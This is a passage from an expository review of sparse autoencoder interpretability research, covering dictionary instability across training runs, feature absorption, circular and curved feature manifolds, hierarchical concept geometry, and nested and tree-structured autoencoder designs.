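Two runs can learn different directions that span the same space. For example, any two perpendicular directions in a plane can be combined to describe every point in it. If one run learns the horizontal and vertical directions and another learns the two diagonals, no latent in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.71 to any in the second, even though both pairs span the same plane.

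Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions is spread across. In a 768-dimensional space, the unstable latents of one run had an effective rank of 450 to 500, while the stable latents had about 620. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also captured the unstable latents of other runs well.

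A region of more than 450 dimensions takes up most of the space, so some overlap between runs is expected. In a second, more specific test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from a latent's decoder direction whether the latent is unstable. The classifier reached an F1 of about 0.7, even though only about a tenth of the latents are unstable, and it did almost as well on dictionaries from other seeds. So the unstable latents of different runs lie in similar parts of the space.

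They also built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions. The directions of 80 features were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 features almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

The example proves that crowded directions can make latents unstable while their subspace remains stable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how much of the instability in GPT-2 arises this way. The example also complicates the idea of uniqueness, because the 20 features were real in the sense that they generated the data, yet we shouldn't expect two runs to find the same list of directions.

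### When do the data allow only one dictionary?

The plane violates a condition in a classical result on sparse descriptions. Suppose each activation is exactly a sum of at most k directions from a known dictionary. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that no activation has two such descriptions if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If an activation had two, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which independence rules out.

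Random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space meet this condition for any k up to 384, which is far above the usual L0. Directions that all lie in one plane fail it for any k of 2 or more, because any three of them are linearly dependent.

An autoencoder also has to find the dictionary. In *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data From Subsamples?* (2015), Hillar and Sommer proved uniqueness for this harder problem. They keep the independence condition and require enough examples of sufficiently varied combinations of features, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same width that describes every example exactly with at most k latents has the same directions, though their order and scale may differ.

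The restriction to equal width matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has. A dictionary that is too wide can include compounds such as "blue square" and describe the same data with fewer active latents. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, but real dictionaries leave part of every activation unexplained.

Varied combinations are needed to separate the features. If French occurs with law in some texts and with cookery in others, French is the only thing those texts have in common. A child feature that never appears without its parent can't be separated in this way. Let w₁ and w₂ again be the directions for "starts with S" and "short", and a and b their strengths. For any number c,

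a·w₁ + b·w₂ = (a − cb)·w₁ + b·(w₂ + c·w₁)

A dictionary with the directions w₁ and w₂ + c·w₁ therefore rebuilds every activation as well as one with w₁ and w₂, and it never needs more latents. The only restriction is that cb must not exceed a, because a latent's value can't be negative. If a lies between 1 and 2 on the word "short" and b lies between 0.5 and 1, every c from 0 to 1 gives a valid dictionary. With c = 0 the two features stay separate, and larger values of c produce absorption. Since all of these dictionaries fit the activations equally well, the sparsity penalty determines which one is learned, and it favours absorption.

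If "short" sometimes appeared without its parent, only c = 0 would let a single latent describe that activation. The theorem could then apply, but training might still absorb part of the parent, as it did on Chanin and colleagues' artificial data.

Training can also fail to find the features even when the data determine them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran another version of their experiment with 3,200 known directions. All features were equally common and appeared independently, with about 20 active at a time in 100 dimensions, so the conditions for uniqueness should hold if there are enough examples. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, but the closely related BatchTopK recovered only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

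Recent theoretical results on sparse autoencoders are also conditional. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Chen and colleagues for a type of autoencoder that adjusts its latents so that groups of them fire at set frequencies. It is guaranteed to recover the true features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. Cui and colleagues calculated the best solutions of standard autoencoders in certain settings and found that they match the true features only under very strict sparsity conditions. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations satisfy the assumptions of the positive results. Parent and child features are common in language, so there is good reason to expect that at least the condition on combinations fails.

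### Can training make the runs agree?

Suvorikova and colleagues cite a position paper in which Song and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should make consistent features a main goal when they evaluate autoencoders. The high agreement between ReLU dictionaries suggests that this goal is attainable, though with somewhat less accurate reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues obtained better agreement with little apparent loss in reconstruction. They pooled the latents of several TopK runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Dictionaries built from the least common latents remained much worse. This method needs several complete runs, so it doesn't show that a single run can find such a dictionary. The further training also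 made some latents less likely to reappear, which suggests that a few unstable directions help reconstruction.

They also list other approaches, including training on text that the language model generated, tying decoder directions to examples in the data, and ordering the latents so that the first ones must reconstruct the activation on their own.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, train for a different kind of consistency. They want one latent to represent a feature on every token where it appears, instead of several latents dividing the tokens between them. Their method takes each latent and its nearest neighbour in decoder direction and adds a penalty on the size of their values across a batch:

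ρ² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, with negative values set to zero, and z lists a latent's values on all tokens in the batch. Suppose a feature appears at strength 1 on four tokens. A single latent that fires on all four has a norm of √4 = 2. If two latents cover two tokens each, their norms add up to 2√2, or about 2.83. The penalty is therefore lower for the single latent, whereas an ordinary sparsity penalty is the same for both arrangements.

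On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, the penalty reduced the absorption rate of BatchTopK from 0.19 to 0.07. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.33 to 0.10, which is less informative because the penalty acts on that similarity directly. The reconstruction preserved the model's predictions about as well as before. These figures are averages over five seeds, but Jin and colleagues used the seeds to calculate error bars and didn't compare latents between them. The results are good evidence that the method reduces absorption, but they don't show whether it makes different runs find the same dictionary.

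Even if two runs learn the same latents, those latents could still be wrong. In the simplest absorption example, every run that reaches the lowest loss learns the same S latent, which doesn't fire on "short". A biased objective can produce the same mistake in every run, so stability may be necessary for a canonical set, but it isn't sufficient.

### Random dictionaries with good scores

If several dictionaries fit the activations, other tests might help identify the right one. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether standard scores can do this by training autoencoders with some weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder rows. In a third, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

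They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The overall scores were close:

| Test | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute of an answer | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The largest gap was in reconstruction, and the baselines did slightly better on editing. An interpretability score near 0.9 therefore doesn't show that training found meaningful directions.

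However, the third baseline is less random than it sounds. A decoder direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point. The latent for "short" in Gemma 2 2B affected the model's spelling even though its similarity to the S direction was only 0.12. Small adjustments to random directions could therefore store much real information, and the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. The experiment is strong evidence that good scores are easy to get, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries contain nothing beyond chance.

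Comparing seeds detects a failure that interpretability scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but a much smaller share of the latents was stable across seeds than in the trained model. The architecture and the dictionary training method were the same in both cases, so the stable latents in the trained model must depend on something it learned.

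The scores can't single out one dictionary because each depends on only some of a dictionary's properties. Reconstruction depends on the sum of the latents' contributions, which is the same for every value of c in the "short" example. Interpretability tests examine latents one at a time, so they don't penalize a dictionary for missing a feature or for dividing one among several clear latents. Probing selects the few latents that work best for a property and ignores the rest. Jin and colleagues' five BatchTopK runs scored almost identically on preserving the model's predictions, averaging 0.962 with a margin of error of 0.0006. On GPT-2, only about half of the latents in such dictionaries reappeared in nearly every run, so similar scores aren't evidence that two runs have learned the same features.

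## Does splitting end when a feature is a curve instead of a direction?

Some properties, such as temperature, colour and age, have many values that shade into one another. A model may place these values along a curve in activation space instead of representing the property by how strongly a single direction is present. Researchers call such a curve, or a similar surface, a feature manifold. A latent adds only one direction, so a dictionary has to combine several latents to follow a curve, or use a different latent for each stretch of it. The second approach, called tiling, has no natural end because the stretches can always be shorter.

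### Tiling a circle

Suppose a feature's values form a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has N latents whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle. Only the latent nearest to a point fires, at the value that reconstructs the point best. If the angle between the point and the latent's direction is θ, the squared error is sin²θ. The error is largest for a point halfway between two neighboring directions, where θ = π/N and the squared error is sin²(π/N).

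If two latents can fire at once, the two nearest directions reconstruct any point exactly, and only the sparsity penalty distinguishes one dictionary from another. The last column gives the sum of the two values, averaged around the circle:

| Latents | Worst squared error, one latent firing | Average sum of values, two latents firing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.273 |
| 8 | 14.6% | 1.055 |
| 16 | 3.8% | 1.013 |
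| 32 | 0.96% | 1.003 |
| 64 | 0.24% | 1.001 |

If only one latent can fire at a time, it takes 32 latents to get the error below 1%, even though the circle spans only two dimensions. Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. If two can fire at once, four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly (two for each axis, because a latent's value can't be negative). Even then, adding more latents still lowers a penalty on the sum of their values, though by less each time.

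The number of latents needed rises steeply with dimension. On an ordinary sphere, a single latent reconstructs only a small cap to within 1%. Dividing the sphere's area by the cap's area gives a minimum of 399 latents. For a sphere in four dimensions, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 4,700.

### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can separate it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of places might be independent parts. A circle doesn't separate this way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

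They found such features by grouping latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructing activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting points. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in calendar order. Days and months also formed rings in Mistral 7B.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carries most of the information about the day that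 these two models use for this task. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model calculates with it.

Each ring lies in a plane, so an activation can still be a sum of contributions from fixed linear subspaces. Engels and colleagues point out that the rings contradict the idea that every feature is one-dimensional but are compatible with linear representation in this wider sense.

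There is evidence for other shapes too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of character counting (Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) as an example of open-ended numbers arranged along a line instead of a loop. In the paper's own experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the model's representations of ages, temperatures and colours formed smooth curves or surfaces. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's predictions gradually.

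### Are there values between the days?

Latents can keep dividing a curve into smaller pieces only if activations fall all along it. If a ring has only seven occupied points, one for each day of the week, seven latents cover it and splitting can stop there. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of intermediate values, since the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday.

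*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 22 times of day. The activation moved in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In another test, the model predicted when a train leaves. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the ring, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours.

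In web text, the preceding words mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use the arcs between days to represent the time of day, and that activations rarely fall there in ordinary text. But the result covers only one concept, which has just seven values. Gupta and colleagues didn't test temperature or colour, which are better candidates for endless splitting.

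### When must a dictionary split a feature?

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of the circle calculation. Suppose a feature spans d dimensions, its values lie at distance t from the origin, and at most k latents may fire for it. If k is smaller than d, reconstructing every value to within a distance ε takes at least

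C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one latent firing, the exponent is 1, so halving ε doubles this minimum. For a six-dimensional feature, halving ε multiplies it by 32 if one latent fires and by 4 if two do. The proof assumes that the values fill at least a small patch of the sphere, which seven separate points would not.

Splitting is unavoidable only when k is smaller than d. When activations contain several features, the theorem applies only if the entire dictionary uses fewer latents per activation than this one feature has dimensions. Most dictionaries let dozens of latents fire on a token, and a circle spans only two dimensions, so the theorem doesn't show that they must split it.

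The sparsity penalty can still favour splitting. Suppose two latents lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss is the usual one, with a penalty of λ = 0.4 times the sum of the latents' values. For a point at (0.71, 0.71), the penalty shrinks both values from 0.71 to 0.51, and the loss is 0.49. A third latent along the diagonal can represent the point alone with a value of 0.8, which lowers the loss to 0.36. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if λ isn't too large, adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, even though the old directions already span that subspace. The penalty favours a "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square" for the same reason.

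This second proof assumes a single feature spread evenly over a sphere and the best possible value for every activation, which a real encoder may not find. It also doesn't cover TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty. In a test on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the TopK latents that supplied 90% of what the dictionary contributed to each feature's subspace. With an L0 of 64, this took about 8 latents for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a 16-dimensional one, or two per dimension. When they lowered L0 to 32, the count for the 16-dimensional feature rose to about 647, while the count for the four-dimensional feature hardly changed. A tight limit on active latents can cause severe splitting, but mainly of features with many dimensions.

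### How real dictionaries represent known curves

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the curve's subspace and fires along the curve's whole length. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and the stretches hardly overlap. In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group of them is enough to represent the curve.

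They trained five designs of autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and tested them on known concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after they had added more latents than the number of dimensions the curve spans, and they conclude that real dictionaries mostly dilute curves.

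Along the curve for years, some latents fire on years with the same last digit and others carry information about the decade, so the latents don't simply divide the curve into consecutive segments. The number of latents alone doesn't show that curvature spread the concept across them, since absorption and composition can also divide a concept among many latents.

Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries of different designs and found that their decoder directions matched only weakly, but their latents' values along a particular curve matched strongly. They suggest that dictionaries from different training runs may differ because many sets of directions describe one curve equally well.

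For a circle, that explanation works only if the tiling is coarse, as in the earlier example of a plane described by two different pairs of directions. If 32 evenly spaced directions are rotated by any angle, each original direction still has a similarity of at least 0.995 to one of the new directions. Fine tiling of circles therefore can't explain latents that have no counterpart in another run.

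Similarity between decoder directions was also a poor guide to which latents belong together. Statistics on which latents fire together clearly separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, but decoder similarity did not. The test used only three latents per concept, but the result may help explain why Engels and colleagues, who grouped latents by decoder similarity, found few features with a clear meaning beyond the calendar rings.

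### Can common curves use up the width?

An extra latent can lower the average loss by covering a rare feature or by tiling a common curve more finely. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) calculated which use lowers the loss more. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is small, the loss on a curve keeps falling slowly as many more latents tile it.

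If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width N. If β is smaller, this number grows only as

N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. A single curve can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a curve and every other feature needed one latent, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

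Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the features. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on hollow spheres, where every value has the same strength, the loss on the higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. When the strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They consider varying strength more realistic, and the rings Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 vary in strength.

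The encoder probably explains the difference. A ReLU latent can pick out a short arc of a circle by firing only when the projection onto its direction exceeds a threshold, but the width of that arc changes with the feature's strength. With a threshold of 0.9, the latent covers 26° on either side of its direction at strength 1 and 63° at strength 2, and it never fires at strength 0.5. This explanation would also reconcile the result with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof, which assumes the best possible latent values instead of those an encoder calculates.

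Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine whether real dictionaries waste width in this way. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. But under their formula, frequencies fall with an exponent of 1 + α, so the measured exponents of 0.57 and 0.74 would make α negative, which isn't valid in their model.

Decoder directions give more direct evidence, since fine tiling should produce neighbours that are almost identical. With 32 latents spaced evenly on a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.98. Few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B had neighbours that close. Some dictionaries contained between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to a neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, those neighbours were all dead. This is fairly strong evidence that fine tiling takes up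 little of these dictionaries. It doesn't rule out coarse tiling, because with eight latents on a circle, neighbours have a similarity of only 0.71.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

If features can have several dimensions, the units of a dictionary could have several too. Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) replaces single latents with groups of decoder directions. For each activation, it keeps the few groups with the largest overall values and sets the others to zero. An active group can use all its directions without an extra penalty, so representing a circle with one group is penalized no more than representing a single direction. A separate penalty on each group's reconstruction map shrinks unneeded dimensions. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution uses one group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace.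 Their proof doesn't cover several features at once.

On GPT-2 Small, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions with three single-direction designs that had the same total number of directions:

| Measure | Best single-direction result | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption (main latents silent) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in naming the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
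| Model's prediction performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Automatic interpretability | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The families include weekdays, months, countries and animals. Accuracy in naming members is the fairest comparison, because every design could use at most six directions. For absorption in families, a whole SASA group was compared with single latents, which gives SASA an advantage. SASA's lower first-letter absorption doesn't depend on this advantage, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored each direction in its groups individually.

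These gains may have little to do with curves, because first letters and countries are categories. A group can represent a parent and its child together without an extra penalty, which removes one reason for absorption. When the groups had two directions instead of six, average absorption in families rose to 43.4%, even though two directions are enough for a flat ring.

In Mistral 7B, 77 latents of an ordinary dictionary responded to month names, compared with 8 SASA groups. The difference is smaller than it looks, because each group has eight directions, for a total of 64. SASA still concentrates the information more, with two groups supplying 67% of the total response to month names, compared with 28% for the top 12 latents. The averages for the 12 months formed a complete ring within the strongest group.

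Grouping directions doesn't automatically identify the right units. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within it. The group could be one feature for calendar time or several features. Grouping also requires researchers to choose a group size, and they still have to interpret the directions within each group.

### A short list of curves

A model could have a fixed, fairly short list of features even if ordinary dictionaries never stopped splitting some of them. "Temperature" would be one entry on the list, described by a subspace and a curve within it. A latent for temperatures around 20 degrees would cover some of the feature's values without being a more basic feature. A canonical set would then have to be unique, complete and atomic at the level of curves, and splitting a curve more finely would not show that the set wasn't canonical.

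This explanation doesn't fit every split. Upper-case and lower-case "L" are two categories, the latent for "short" covers one word, and the base64 latents separate letters from digits. None of these splits requires a continuous curve, and the Gemma Scope result makes it unlikely that fine tiling accounts for most latents in those dictionaries. Coarse tiling may still be common. To measure it, researchers could follow a continuous concept such as temperature through dictionaries of increasing width and check whether new latents keep covering shorter ranges or the number of latents for the concept levels off at about two per dimension.

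## Can a dictionary be built that keeps both parents and children?

Many of the splits that curvature doesn't explain run from general to specific, as with "starts with S" and "short". If a language model arranges its features this way, a better dictionary would have one latent that fires on every case of the parent feature, and separate latents for its children. Several recent designs aim for this. Some evidence about hierarchy in language models doesn't depend on autoencoders.

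### Hierarchy in a model's output vectors

A language model has an output vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final activation ℓ by each of these vectors and turns the results into probabilities. The odds of token y against token y′ are therefore

exp(ℓ · (g(y) − g(y′)))

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derive from this formula that adding the direction for "animal" to ℓ should make all animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "robin". If it changed those odds, the direction would mix "animal" with "mammal" or "bird". The animal direction must therefore have the same product with the output vectors of all animal words. Park and colleagues prove that, under this requirement, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles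 to it. If "animal" is (1, 0), for example, "bird" must be (1, b) for some number b. The activation for "short" had the same form, w1 + w2, in the proof that absorption lowers the loss.

They tested this on Gemma 2B, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each concept had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They first whitened the output vectors, rescaling them so that their coordinates were uncorrelated and varied equally. Then they estimated each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where 1 means membership, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words scored close to 0. Adding a parent direction to the activation changed the odds between words that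 differ in the parent concept, but not between words that differ only in the child concept.

The held-out words are good evidence that the output vectors encode membership in these concepts, but the right angles are much weaker evidence. The essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same geometry for invented categories, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for randomly generated output vectors. Words for joy were also at right angles to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

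The essay attributes this to whitening in a space with many dimensions. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all its tokens at right angles. Suppose six tokens lie along six axes, and someone invents a category "blegg" for the first three and a subcategory "lant" for the first. Under Park and colleagues' definitions, the vector for "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of the "blegg" vector with the difference between the two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as the theorem predicts for a real hierarchy. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its tokens can't all be at right angles, but two random directions in that space are nearly so, with a typical cosine similarity of only 0.02.

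### A by-product of word statistics?

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) repeated the test of right angles, using randomly assigned parents as a control. The cosine between the parent's vector and the difference was near 0 for real parents and clearly different for random ones. But this control doesn't answer the essay's objection. In the six-token example, the cosine is 0 for the invented parent "blegg" and −0.5 for the category containing the other three tokens. The test detects that the parent's word list includes the child's, which is also true in any invented hierarchy.

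Nava and Wyart's main result starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often in text. Suppose "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each have a co-occurrence score of 1 with themselves, *a* with their nearest relative, and *b* with the other two, where *a* is larger than *b*. Word2vec-style word vectors capture the strongest patterns in these scores first. The contrast between plants and animals has a strength (an eigenvalue) of 1 + *a* − 2*b*, and the contrast between birds and fish has a strength of 1 − *a*. The first is larger whenever *a* is larger than *b*. With the rate of decay that Nava and Wyart fitted to real text, the values are about 1.07 and 0.92. The vectors therefore capture the broad division first, even though the calculation uses only co-occurrence scores and no category labels.

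They proved this for larger trees and tested it on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors followed the predicted order from broad to narrow much better than shuffled words did. Vectors calculated from the fitted co-occurrence scores alone also reproduced the right angles that Park and colleagues found. So the hierarchy in Gemma's output vectors is real, but it may simply result from which words appear together.

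In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for parents in the middle layers and tested whether models use them. From prompts such as "Osaka is part of", they calculated a linear map from the activation for a child to the activation for its parent. Inverting this map gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They calculated the map for places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on places in Asia and Africa.

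On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent for 52% of research topics and 93% of organizations, with places, people and organisms in between. The researchers then subtracted the direction for the real parent and added the direction for another. The model then assigned the new parent a higher probability in 35 to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. For example, the edit made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but failed to make it call LeBron James a tennis player instead of a basketball player. The method worked less well on some models, and the researchers tested only relations that the model had already learned.

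These interventions are the best evidence here that models use information about parents, but they don't determine how a dictionary should represent a child. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the vector for "bird" includes the whole vector for "animal". A "bird" latent that has absorbed "animal" would therefore point in the right direction for "bird". The problem would be that the dictionary's "animal" latent doesn't fire on birds.

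### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, in 2025. As Martin-Linares and Ling describe the design, it puts the latents in a fixed order and marks off several prefixes, each of which contains the one before. A dictionary of 24,576 latents might have prefixes of 1,536, 4,608, 13,824 and 24,576. The decoder produces one reconstruction from each prefix, and training minimizes the sum of their errors:

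loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen prefix sizes. The loss usually also includes a small term that revives dead latents. The first latents have to reconstruct every activation without the later ones, so they can't leave part of it to a later, more specific latent.

We can calculate the effect on absorption for "starts with S" and "short". In the family of dictionaries used earlier, δ measures absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose the first prefix contains only the S latent and the second contains both latents. On "short", the activation is w1 + w2 but the S latent contributes only (1 − δ)w1, so the first prefix has a squared error of 1 + δ². The full dictionary still reconstructs the activation exactly. Since "short" makes up 5% of activations, absorption now adds 0.05δ² to the first prefix's mean squared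 error.

Complete absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the loss. If the decoder directions have length 1 and the penalty is on the latents' values, it reduces the penalty by 0.03λ, so it lowers the total only if λ is above about 1.7. Partial absorption still helps at smaller λ, because for small δ the reduction in the penalty is proportional to δ and the added loss is proportional to δ². With λ = 0.1, the best value of δ is about 0.05. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty on values, so absorption helps only when the parent is completely inactive and another latent can be used in its place. This is also when absorption adds the most to the first prefix's loss.

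In practice, most of the active latents come from the first prefix. In Cao and colleagues' Matryoshka dictionary for GPT-2 Small, with the four prefixes above and an L0 of 32, about 21 of the active latents come from the first 1,536 and the remaining 11 from the other 23,040.

### The cost of narrow inner levels

The first prefix is a narrow dictionary, so it hedges. With the S latent alone, the best direction was w1 + 0.24w2. Adding a second level with its own latent for "short" reduces the hedging but doesn't remove it. If both levels count equally and there is no sparsity penalty, the best direction for the S latent becomes about w1 + 0.12w2. Some hedging remains because the second latent's value can't be negative, so it can't correct the mixture on other S words.

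Giving the first level less weight reduces the hedging but also weakens the protection against absorption:

| Weight on the first level's error | "Short" mixed into the S latent | Best degree of absorption, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary autoencoder) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The two effects are calculated separately here, so the figures are only a guide to the trade-off. A wider first level would leave room for "short", but the most common concepts that still didn't fit would have the same problem.

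Nesting can also do badly on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark on which a Matryoshka autoencoder recovers almost none of these features, while a TopK autoencoder recovers nearly all of them. The cause may be BatchTopK rather than the nested loss. Many Matryoshka autoencoders use BatchTopK to choose their active latents, and it failed almost completely in a similar experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, even without nesting. Training with the nested loss and ordinary TopK on the same data would separate the two explanations.

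### Trees with explicit parents

A Matryoshka dictionary sorts latents into levels but doesn't record which latent is the parent of which, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They usually rely on coverage, the share of a child's activations on which the proposed parent also fires. Cao and colleagues show that coverage can mislead. In one of their dictionaries, latent 3098 fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, but most of the more specific latents they could interpret fire only when it does. In another, latent 1343 fires on time words such as "today" and "morning". It also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so coverage makes it a parent of latent 15275, which fires on those two words.

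They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child latent fires, and treat the probe's direction as the true direction of the child's concept. The parent's and child's decoder directions must both align with it, so that each latent helps reconstruct the concept. This rules out the political latent but keeps latent 7487, which fires on "Monday". The second condition isn't enough either, because latent 4002, which responds to prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", aligns with the "Monday" direction better than latent 1343 does, although it is hardly a more general concept.

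The Tree SAE has parent-child links built in. Every latent below the first level is assigned one parent or attached to an artificial root, and the autoencoder sets a child's value to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The "short" latent could then fire only if the S latent also fired. This rule alone can't prevent absorption, because a parent value of 0.01 would satisfy it. The Tree SAE therefore also uses a nested loss, which trains each level to reconstruct the activation together with all the levels above it.

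The assignment of children changes during training. Cao and colleagues record the total loss on the tokens where each parent fires and divide it by that parent's number of children. They then give unused latents to the parents with the highest loss per child. If one parent has a total loss of 12 and another has 5, the first of three spare latents goes to the first parent (12 against 5), the second goes to the same parent (6 against 5), and the third goes to the second parent (5 against 4). A parent therefore gets more children because it fires often or reconstructs badly, whether or not its concept has many natural subdivisions.

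On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, the Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka, roughly matched it on absorption and splitting, and was slightly worse on composition. It also contained substantially more parent–child pairs in which both latents were among the five that aligned best with the child's probe. This last result is less impressive because the training loss pushes parents and children towards this alignment.

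Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time on average, so they seem to cover different cases. Parents and children had nearly perpendicular decoder directions, with an average absolute similarity of 0.044 in a two-level tree. This fits the idea that a child adds a refinement to its parent, but two random directions in 768 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, with an average of 0.03.

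The rigid links have two drawbacks. Cao and colleagues report that the design has many dead latents compared with other designs, and halfway through training they attach the latents that are still dead to the root so that these can fire freely. Also, when a child feature appears without its parent, its latent can't fire.

### Choosing latents in sequence

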